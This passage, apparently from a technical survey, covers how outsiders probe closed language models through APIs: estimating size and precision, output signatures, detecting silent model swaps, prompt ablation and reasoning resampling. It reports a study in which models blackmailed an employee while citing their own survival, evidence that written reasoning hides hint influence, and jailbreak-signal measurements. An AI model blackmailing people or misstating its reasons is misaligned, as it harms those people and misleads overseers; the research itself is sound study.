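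The BF16 results are more informative than the FP32 ones, because twenty logprobs are very unlikely to fit BF16 by accident, while FP32 is the default when no coarser format fits. A server that multiplied BF16 logits by a 32-bit scaling factor before softmax would also produce an FP32 result. The change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could therefore reflect a new way of training and serving models, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, or only a change in the last step of the computation. Neither a BF16 nor an FP32 result shows the format of the weights.

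Coarse logits also make the earlier extraction methods harder. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding logits in that range adds noise to any matrix whose rank an outsider is trying to measure.

A provider could block the search by adding a little noise to the logprobs. Zhang and colleagues considered the method safe to publish partly because, they wrote, no current frontier model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic exposes logprobs any more. That claim is too strong, since according to OpenAI's guide, GPT-5.2 supports logprobs when reasoning is off.

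### Using obscure facts to estimate size

A model's text output alone can give a rough idea of its size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, starts from the idea that a model can reason its way to some answers but has to store others, such as the year a little-known museum opened. Li cites research suggesting that models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts should have more parameters.

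Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, then removed 89 that were ambiguous or wrong. Many ask for a founding year. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li set the tiers by testing which of six models, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, could answer each question. A model's score is the average of its accuracy on the seven tiers.

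Across 93 open models, the score rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count $N$, in billions:

$$\text{score} \approx 24\% + 15.9\% \times \log_{10} N$$

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted the score better than the number of parameters used for each token, as one would expect if the facts are spread across all the experts.

Li tested the line by leaving out one model at a time and estimating its size from the others. Half the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the truth, and 86% were within a factor of 3. Some were far off. The method estimated 490 billion parameters for a Nemotron model that has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Li's 90% intervals extend a factor of 3.2 above and below each estimate.

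| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion | 279 billion–2.9 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 74–753 billion |

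These figures are less certain than their intervals suggest. Only two of the open models used for calibration were large enough to anchor estimates above about a trillion parameters. The score also depends on how willing a model is to guess. With reasoning off, the estimate fell from 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the later models declining to answer more often, and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds. Penalising wrong answers would shift individual estimates by a factor of two or three, depending on the developer.

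Reasoning can also distort size estimates. Turning it on raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 percentage points. On Li's line, that increase corresponds to a model 12 times as large, although the weights were the same.

The argument from storage capacity is also weak, because the questions by themselves set almost no lower limit on a model's size. Li puts the information in an exact founding year at about 9 bits. Even if all 1,400 answers held that much, a model could store them in roughly 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The estimates depend on closed models having the same relationship between size and obscure knowledge as open ones, which might not hold if the developers of closed models train on much more or better data.

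Li checked whether newer models store more facts in the same number of parameters. After adjusting for size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the top of the confidence interval, 0.33 points a month, would make a model appear about 1.8 times as large after a year of progress. Li's data rule out the much faster improvement seen on reasoning tests, but not an increase large enough to affect the size estimates.

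Wrong answers can also help show whether two models are related, because models that share weights or training history tend to produce the same false answers to obscure questions. Li found little overlap in false answers between consecutive GPT-5 releases and concluded that OpenAI had retrained the model each time.

### Linking an output to a model

Shared mistakes can suggest that two models are related, but the geometry of a model's outputs can identify the exact model. This would help someone check, for example, whether leaked weights are genuine. Researchers call this geometric pattern a signature, and it arises from the model's architecture, so the developer doesn't have to add it.

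The simplest signature is the linear signature, which follows from the low-rank structure of the logits. In the four-token model from earlier sections, the logprobs of C and D always add up to twice the logprob of A. An output that breaks this rule can't have come from that model. Anyone who has collected enough outputs to work out the rule can check new outputs against it, but can also easily forge the signature by making up numbers that satisfy the rule.

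The ellipse signature adds a condition that is harder to meet. The earlier calculations with the four-token model left out normalisation. With it, all the hidden states lie on a circle, $h_1^2 + h_2^2 = 2$, which the final projection layer stretches into an ellipse. If $b$ and $c$ are the log-odds of B and C against A, then $c = h_2$ and $b = h_2 - h_1$, so every output satisfies

$$(c - b)^2 + c^2 = 2$$

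The hidden state (1, 1) gives $b = 0$ and $c = 1$, which satisfy the ellipse equation. A forger who knew only the linear rule might choose $b = 0$, $c = 2$ and log-odds of −2 for D. That output obeys the linear rule but violates the ellipse equation, whose left side comes to 8.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* tests this on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss. The researchers adjusted each model's outputs to satisfy the linear rules of the others. The ellipse still identified the right model, because the outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to that model's ellipse than to any other. It also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

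To forge this signature with known methods, an outsider has to find the ellipse, which takes about $d^2/2$ outputs (see the previous section). Each output takes on the order of $d$ queries, and prompts have to get longer as short ones run out, so the total API cost grows as $d^3 \log d$. Computing the ellipse from those outputs then takes on the order of $(d^2)^3 = d^6$ steps. The researchers tested this on a model with a hidden size of only 64. They estimated that the outputs alone would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's small babbage-002 model and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices.

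The same difficulty stops outsiders from checking the signature of a large closed model, unless the provider shares the ellipse. The researchers imagine a law that requires providers to give it to a trusted third party. If a user then sued over a harmful output and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the signature. Someone could still cheat by stitching real outputs into a false conversation, though a network that reconstructs prompts from outputs might reveal that the parts don't match. More basically, the user would need more than the text of the output. They would need logprobs for at least $d$ tokens at each step, and the major commercial APIs return 20 at most.

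### Signatures based on token order

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, June 2026) removed the need for logprobs by using only the order of the tokens from most to least likely as the signature. In the three-token model from the first section, the logit for No is always halfway between those for Yes and Maybe. Ignoring ties, the model can therefore produce only two of the six possible orders: Yes, No, Maybe and the reverse. A real model can produce only a vanishingly small share of the possible orders, and a second model is extremely unlikely to be able to produce an order that the first model produces.

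Checking a ranking requires the final layer of a candidate model. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then determines whether any hidden state could produce that ranking. This suits leaked weights, because an outsider could test a few rankings from the official API against the leaked file.

The signature is extremely sensitive to changes in a model's weights. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues took 100 full rankings from Pythia 70M, then trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not produce any of the 100 rankings. The signature is therefore good for confirming an exact copy but useless for recognising a model that someone has fine-tuned and resold.

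Part of a token ranking can be enough to rule out a model. In a test with one ranking from Olmo 3 8B, the top 2,481 tokens ruled out that model's instruction-tuned version. Commercial APIs list far fewer tokens, but a user who can ban tokens can get a longer ranking by banning the top token, recording the next one and repeating. Under OpenAI's old limit of 300 biased tokens per request, this would have revealed roughly the top 300. That would rule out an unrelated random matrix, which failed before the 100th token in the Pythia test, but not a closely related model.

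Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues proved that forging a final layer that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. When they tried it on a random 128 × 64 matrix, they generally failed with more than 50 rankings. Three of five attempts succeeded with 48, but the resulting matrices could not produce any of 2,000 other rankings from the original. The proof concerns forging weights, and whether someone could fake a single ranking without finding the weights remains an open question.

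Rankings can also leak an approximate copy of the final layer. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues replaced the logits with rank positions and applied singular value decomposition, which revealed the hidden size and roughly recovered the layer's subspace. A list of banned tokens, which researchers had proposed as a defence against extraction, is therefore less safe than it seemed. For Pythia 70M, a provider could list between about 370 and 16,000 tokens and reveal the signature without revealing the layer.

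| Signature | Output needed | Who can check it | Can someone forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Logprobs for more than $d$ tokens | Anyone with the final layer or enough outputs | Yes |
| Ellipse | Logprobs for at least $d$ tokens | Anyone with the final layer's exact parameters or the ellipse | Possible for small models, impractical for large ones |
| Ranking | Order of hundreds or thousands of tokens | Anyone with the candidate model's final layer | Matching weights are NP-hard to find; faking one output is an open question |

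### Detecting a change from one output token

Often a user only needs to know whether a provider is still running the same model, not which model it is. Knowing this matters for all the measurements described so far, since logits that an outsider collects over several weeks are of little use if the provider replaces the model halfway through.

The logprob tracking method of Chauvin and colleagues sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output with its top logprobs. Because logprobs fluctuate, the user repeats this several times in each of two periods and averages each token's logprob. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$, the test statistic over $n$ tokens is

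$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

When a token is missing from one reply's list, the user fills in the lowest logprob on that list. In the toy model with the tokens Yes, No and Maybe, suppose an update lowers the logit for Yes from 2 to 1.9. The three logprobs shift by 0.035, 0.065 and 0.065, so $S$ is 0.055. To judge whether that is more than noise, the user pools the replies from both periods, splits them at random many times and recalculates $S$ each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the observed one.

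Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models. The smallest change they could reliably detect was one step of ordinary fine-tuning on a single example. They could also detect the removal of about 0.1% of the weights. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the weights, was harder to detect. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

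At the GPT-4.1 prices used in the study, logprob tracking with one request an hour costs $0.14 a year. An existing method that compares samples of text would cost $146 a year and was less accurate. But logprob tracking works only where the API returns logprobs, and 23% of the endpoints reachable in the study returned them.

They monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 probable changes. All but three involved open-weight models, where customers might expect to know exactly what they are getting. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The providers have not confirmed these detections. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The test can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and a provider could evade it by recognising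 the "x" requests and continuing to answer them with the old model.

### Detecting changes without logprobs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) for APIs that return only text. It uses prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change in their logits can break the tie. For example, if the tokens are equally likely at a temperature of 0.001, raising one logit by 0.01 makes its token about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

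Exact ties for the most likely first token should be rare, but rounding and server noise make them common enough to find. The user sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce different first tokens. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The user then samples each kept prompt 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. Later checks sample five prompts three times each and measure how far the answers have moved from that mix.

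In tests on altered open models, B3IT gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The closest text-only alternative reached 88% but would cost $67 a year. When models were changed by a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's figure was still 87%.

A 23-day trial on 53 endpoints detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin asks providers to disclose all such changes and to return logprobs at least for open-weight models, where there is no secret to protect.

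B3IT works on some reasoning models, where the user can turn reasoning off or compare the first word of the visible reasoning. It failed on two GPT-oss endpoints at Amazon that hid the reasoning. GPT-6 Astra also hides its reasoning and doesn't accept a temperature setting, so B3IT in its current form would not work on it.

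## Explaining an answer by changing the prompt and sampling again

The measurements so far describe a model as a whole. To find out why it gave a particular answer, an outsider can change part of the prompt and see how much the answer changes. This doesn't require knowing the hidden size or the final projection layer. It takes the fewest queries when the API returns logprobs for the answers of interest, but it can also work with text alone.

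### What one sentence contributes

Suppose a prompt contains a short article and a question with the answer Yes or No. If $u_+$ and $u_-$ are the two tokens' rows of $W$, the shared constant cancels from the log-odds, as before:

$$\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}) = (h \cdot u_+ - C) - (h \cdot u_- - C) = h \cdot (u_+ - u_-)$$

The log-odds are the most useful number an API returns because they are an exact projection of the last hidden state. A single logprob, by contrast, also depends on every other token in the vocabulary. If an edit gave the word "Perhaps" half of the probability and changed nothing else, the logprobs of Yes and No would both fall by 0.69, but their log-odds would stay the same.

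In leave-one-out ablation, an analyst deletes one sentence from the prompt, asks again and records the change in the log-odds of the answer. Suppose the API returns log-probabilities of −0.1 for Yes and −2.5 for No, so the log-odds of Yes are 2.4. Without the article's third sentence, it returns −0.9 and −0.6, so the log-odds fall to −0.3 and No becomes more likely than Yes. The third sentence therefore contributed 2.4 − (−0.3) = 2.7 to the log-odds, which multiplied the odds of Yes over No by $e^{2.7} \approx 15$.

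A prompt with $N$ sentences takes $N + 1$ requests. Chlenski and colleagues used the method on 3,270 reading questions with 27,516 removable sentences, or about 30,800 requests per model. Because a model may write "true", "True" or "TRUE", they summed the probabilities of nine spellings of each answer before calculating the log-odds. $C$ still cancels, but the result is close to a single projection only when one spelling of each answer dominates.

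If an outsider changes only one sentence of the prompt, that change causes any shift in the answer beyond server noise. The method doesn't show which of the model's layers used the sentence or how.

A contribution of zero also doesn't show that the model ignored the sentence. If the deletion changes the hidden state by $\Delta h$, the log-odds change by $\Delta h \cdot (u_+ - u_-)$, which is zero when $\Delta h$ is perpendicular to $u_+ - u_-$. Chlenski and colleagues could compare these two vectors directly on open models, and found that their cosine similarity was mostly near zero and reached only about 0.4. Most of the change in the hidden state therefore did not affect the log-odds.

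### How deletion can mislead

Redundant sentences are the main problem. Suppose sentences A and B both report the same fact:

| Sentences in the prompt | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2.4 |
| Only A | 2.4 |
| Only B | 2.4 |
| Neither | −0.3 |

Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each a contribution of zero, although together they contribute 2.7. Leave-one-out makes the opposite error when the model needs both sentences to reach the answer. Deleting either one then lowers the log-odds by 2.7, so the two contributions add up to twice the real total.

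Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, give the example of an agent that has to email a contract to Alice. Its prompt contains a trusted directory entry and an outdated address. The outdated address may have no influence while the directory entry is there, but determine the recipient if the entry is missing. They built 450 tasks with eight removable facts each and ran open models on all 256 combinations of facts. For a set of facts $B$, they calculate the interaction

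$$I(B) = \sum_{Z \subseteq B} (-1)^{|B| - |Z|}\, s(Z)$$

where $s(Z)$ is the model's score for an answer when the prompt contains only the facts in $Z$. Using the log-odds in the table as scores, the interaction of A and B is 2.4 − 2.4 − 2.4 + (−0.3) = −2.7. The negative value reveals the overlap that single deletions missed. A related calculation, the Shapley value, averages each sentence's effect over every order in which it could join the prompt, and credits A and B with 1.35 each.

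Deleting every possible combination of sentences soon becomes impractical, since a 20-sentence prompt has more than a million. Deleting every pair takes only 190 extra requests and would catch a fact that appears twice, but not one that appears three times.

Deletion can also leave a prompt that no one would write. A later "she" may lose the name it refers to, and the model's response to the broken text may have little to do with the missing information. Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that future tests use edits that preserve the prompt's meaning. Liao and colleagues avoided the problem in another experiment by keeping a statement the same and changing only a label that marked its source as trusted or untrusted. Adding a statement that contradicted the correct action lowered that action's score by 2.08 with the trusted label and 1.10 with the untrusted one. The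 label therefore mattered, but statements from a source the models had been told not to rely on still affected the scores considerably.

Some deletions interfere with the measurement. The prompts in Chlenski and colleagues' study include an instruction to reply only with "true" or "false". If a deletion removes that instruction, the model may begin its reply with another word, and one of the two answers may drop out of the top 20 tokens. Chlenski and colleagues excluded a case whenever either answer was missing before or after the deletion, which risks discarding the deletions that had the largest effects. When one answer is missing, the list still gives a bound on the log-odds. If "true" has a logprob of −0.01 and the last token on the list has a logprob of −9, then "false" is at −9 or below, and the log-odds of "true" over "false" are at least 8.99.

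### What 20 logprobs leave out

A short list of logprobs works well for a yes-or-no question because both answers usually appear on it, but many safety questions depend on less likely tokens. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. At each step of the reply, it compares the logits of about 50 tokens associated with refusing, such as "Sorry", with those of about 50 associated with complying, such as "Sure".

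With full logits from four open models, the average over the first five tokens separated successful from failed jailbreaks fairly well. Its AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77. Park and colleagues then simulated a restricted API on Llama 3.1 8B by discarding everything outside the top $k$:

| Type of jailbreak | Refusal tokens visible at $k = 20$ | Correlation with the full signal at $k = 20$ | Correlation at $k = 200$ |
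|---|---|---|---|
| Several turns of conversation | 2.7% | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| Computer-generated suffix | 3.2% | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Fixed template | 2.0% | −0.07 | 0.39 |

At $k = 20$, the truncated score agreed with the full one on whether refusal or compliance was ahead only 52% to 58% of the time, little better than chance. Even a list ten times as long as OpenAI's maximum would recover only part of the signal. Park and colleagues suggest, as future work, using logit bias to recover the missing values, which could work where an API still accepts it.

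### Counting replies instead

Without logprobs, the outsider has to count sampled replies. For an answer with probability $p$, the standard error after $n$ replies, as a fraction of $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - p}{pn}}$$

Estimating an answer's probability of 0.01 with a standard error of 10% of that value takes about 10,000 replies. Being 95% confident that the estimate is within 10% takes about 38,000. If the answer never appears in $n$ replies, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is about $3/n$.

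Sampling works well enough for large effects. In the earlier example, 128 replies to each version of the prompt would measure the third sentence's contribution as 2.7 with a standard error of about 0.4. But if another sentence contributes only 0.1, distinguishing that from zero at two standard errors takes about 10,500 replies to each version. For an article with 20 sentences, the total is about 220,000 replies, compared with 21 requests when logprobs are available.

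### Resampling written reasoning

The same approach can show which reasoning steps mattered if the model writes out its reasoning and the user can restart it from any point in the text. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) generate 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it, then compare the final answers. Of the first 100, they keep only those in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning, since a paraphrase wouldn't show whether the sentence mattered.

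They applied this to 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences that did calculations. The average solution had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Restarting a solution of that length 100 times at each sentence would generate roughly 30 million tokens, assuming the new endings are about as long as the originals.

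*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures a step by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning that here means the probability of reaching the original final answer after the step, minus the probability just before it. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The probability didn't change the first time, but it rose from 52% to 94% the second time, when the model found a sign error in the position of a point.

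They used 50 continuations per step, which gives each estimate a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. To reduce the noise, they pooled neighbouring steps and looked for places where the probability jumped and stayed at its new level. A step counted as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had moved the probability by more than 10 points. Only about 2% of steps met this standard for Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, and the share was lower with it on.

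Language models that read the solutions were poor at finding these steps. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the data. Training helped, but mostly on solutions with wrong answers, where the decisive step was often the statement of the answer. On correct solutions, even trained judges reached only 10% to 20% of the maximum. Reading a chain of reasoning is therefore an unreliable way to identify its decisive step.

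A step can be necessary even if its advantage is low, as Du and colleagues point out. If the model would almost always have carried out a calculation anyway, the probability was already high beforehand, so the calculation gets no credit. To test whether the model needs its reasoning, researchers can cut the reasoning short and make the model answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that on some tasks this left the distribution of answers essentially unchanged.

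Models also restate content that researchers remove from their reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly until a sentence's content no longer appears in the rest of the text. They studied a fictional scenario in which four open models sometimes blackmailed an employee, and the models' reasoning included statements about protecting their own survival. Those statements disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, although a reader who took the reasoning at face value would have attributed the blackmail to self-preservation. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

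Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision, but sentences the model had generated itself at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. Handwritten edits can therefore make the reasoning seem less important than it is, just as an unnatural deletion can distort a test of the prompt.

### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

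The same team studied 40 multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. For each question, they picked a response that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first part of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. As they copied more of the reasoning, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small decisions in the reasoning. For instance, the word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

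Du and colleagues found a different pattern when they added a proposed verdict to moral dilemmas given to Qwen3-1.7B. The model agreed with the verdict 95% of the time when the prompt included it and 37% without it. Adding the verdict also reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%, which suggests that the verdict had often settled the answer before the reasoning began. In both experiments, the influence came from a sentence in the prompt, so leave-one-out ablation could detect it even if it never appeared in the written reasoning.

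### What hidden reasoning prevents

All these studies of reasoning used open models. The largest commercial providers either heavily summarise their models' reasoning or withhold it (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*). A summary may describe the overall approach, but it doesn't provide the exact text needed to restart the model. Resampling from the summary would test the effect of text the model never used. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) points out that a correct answer can come from sound or faulty reasoning, and that an outsider can't tell which without the original reasoning text.

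Changing the prompt still works, because the outsider can treat everything between the prompt and the answer as a single step. It measures a sentence's total effect, including any influence on the hidden reasoning. That effect is no longer a projection of one hidden state, because each reply involves different reasoning and therefore a different state. The method also uses more tokens. If each reply includes 4,200 tokens of reasoning, the 10,500 replies needed to detect a contribution of 0.1 would use 44 million tokens for each version of the prompt.

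### Asking the model how confident it is

It is much cheaper to ask the model for its confidence as a number. Researchers long considered these numbers worse than logprobs because models overstated their confidence and favoured round figures. Hsiao finds that this has changed for models that grade other models' work. Hsiao compared two methods. The first asked for a rating and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their logprobs. The second asked for a true-or-false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, after warning the model that it had been overconfident in the past and telling it to argue both sides before deciding.

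As the grading criteria became more subjective, the logprob method held up better on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while stated confidence held up better on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Stated confidence also agreed steadily more with human ratings from one GPT generation to the next, while the logprob method's agreement fluctuated.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to logprobs, because only the confidence prompt let the model write out arguments before answering. The newer models also returned fewer logprobs. Hsiao tested only grading tasks, and compared several generations of models only within the GPT family. Stated confidence looks like a good substitute for logprobs when an outsider wants to know how far to trust a verdict, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt produced the verdict. Unlike the log-odds, it also has no known mathematical relation to the hidden state.

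### Asking the model for its reasons

Outsiders can also ask a model to explain its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether the explanation is faithful by checking whether it mentions a factor if, and only if, adding that factor changed the decision. This test needs only text. In the earlier example, deleting the third sentence changed the likely answer from Yes to No, so a faithful explanation should mention what that sentence said.

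Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test explanations by how well they help someone predict the model's other answers. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. A second model then predicted the first one's answer to a similar case in which at most two or so details differed. It made one prediction without seeing the explanation and one after reading it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the accuracies without and with the explanation, the score is

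$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For instance, an increase from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which gives a score of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11% and 37%. Mayne and colleagues conclude that explanations are worth using despite their flaws.

The score alone doesn't show that the explanations gave the models' real reasons, since any sensible explanation might help with prediction. Mayne and colleagues checked this by swapping in an explanation from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The models' own explanations seem to contain some information about them that other models' explanations lack, but another model without access to their internals could provide about nine-tenths of the benefit.

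Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It did not swerve, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved, an inconsistency that an outsider would have discovered only by changing the prompt.

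*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, warning that models may give coherent but misleading explanations and that asking for an explanation may change the decision. An outsider can avoid the second problem by asking for the explanation in a separate message after the answer, though the model may then just construct a justification for it.

The newest models Mayne and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all of which developers have since superseded. The test questions also gave the models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and the tests leave open whether a model with such an incentive would give equally informative explanations.

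## Studying an open or imitation model in place of the closed one

Changing the prompt shows which words affected an answer, but not how the model's layers produced it. An outsider can investigate this by examining a surrogate, a different model whose weights are available. The surrogate may be an existing open model or one trained to copy the closed model's outputs.

GPT-2, an early open model, correctly continues the prompt "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have traced this behaviour to a small group of attention heads, which are units inside the attention sublayers that each move information between positions in their own way. A closed model that also continues with "Mary" may have similar heads, but the matching output does not establish that it does.

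### What the inference assumes

The behaviour being studied has to come from the closed model itself. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that a commercial product may also contain a hidden system prompt, filters, web search and other components, any of which could be responsible. The provider may also change the model. The researchers cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's results shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. They conclude that closed models are unsuitable for mechanistic interpretability, and that even open weights are only sometimes enough.

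The two models also have to produce the behaviour in the same way, and it isn't obvious what "the same" means for models with different numbers of layers and heads. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five possible meanings. Components in the two models might do the same job, sit at similar depths, appear at similar points in training, connect to other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of weight space. Checking any of these requires access to the internals of both models, or to saved copies from their training.

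Without the internals, the outsider has to assume that models which behave alike usually work alike.

### Same outputs from different computations

A small example shows why this doesn't follow automatically. Two models each take three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Model 1 compares $a$ with $b$, stores a 1 if they differ, and then compares the stored value with $c$. Model 2 compares $b$ with $c$ first and then compares the stored value with $a$.

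| $a, b, c$ | Stored value in Model 1 | Stored value in Model 2 | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The models give the same answers on all eight inputs, so they also respond identically to any change in the input, and leave-one-out ablation can't tell them apart. Someone with access to the internals could easily do so, because the stored value in Model 1 always shows whether $a$ and $b$ differ, while the one in Model 2 matches this only half the time. Activation patching also separates them. If a researcher runs both models on (1, 0, 0) but swaps in the stored value from (0, 0, 0), Model 1's answer changes to 0 and Model 2's stays at 1.

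Trained networks also differ in this way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 small recurrent networks that all tracked, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence had contained an odd number of 1s. It used activation patching to find the smallest set of hidden units that carried this information in each network. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

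They ran a similar test on the Mary-and-John task with GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random training seed. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer, and the other five needed two each. Under a stricter criterion, some of the five needed two heads and others three. These differences are modest, but someone who had studied only GPT-2 small could have predicted only that a handful of heads would carry the answer in the other models, not how many.

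Some features are more consistent across models. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. These heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps at every size, although their positions varied more than their timing. However, all these models learned from the same data, which is almost certainly not true of a closed model and its surrogate. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, which doesn't show that they had the same function.

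The tools for finding mechanisms carry over more widely. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have adapted steering vectors and circuit analysis to architectures other than the transformer, with varying success. But the same tool may find different things in different models.

### How closely open and closed models agree

Chlenski and colleagues measured how well one model can stand in for another, which they call surrogate fidelity. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on four benchmarks with fixed answer choices. Most of their analysis uses the 3,270 true-or-false reading questions mentioned earlier, which come from the BoolQ benchmark.

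For each pair of models, they calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. Their "prediction fidelity" is the $r^2$ for the log-odds of the answer, and their "attribution fidelity" is the $r^2$ for the change in log-odds after deleting each sentence. They also compared internal measurements for the five models they ran themselves.

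| Comparison on BoolQ (median $r^2$) | Open with open | Open with closed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.650 | 0.669 |
| Effect of deleting each sentence | 0.399 | 0.404 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 | – |
| How far each deletion moves the last hidden state | 0.843 | – |
| How closely that movement lines up with the log-odds direction | 0.201 | – |
| One model's attention, used to predict the other's deletion effects | 0.005 | 0.001 |

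The models therefore agreed more on answers than on which sentences supported them. Agreement on deletions between open and closed models varied widely around the median, from 0.031 to 0.555.

The team counted all six models it accessed through APIs as closed, but three were Llama models with public weights that it lacked the computing capacity to run. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had closed weights, so half of the 30 open–closed pairs contain no closed model.

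Server noise doesn't explain the low agreement on deletions. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times and found that noise would still have allowed an $r^2$ of 0.913 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the noisiest pair. The repeats also illustrated the problem of models changing over time. Gemini gave identical outputs in all five runs, but its deletion effects correlated at only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier.

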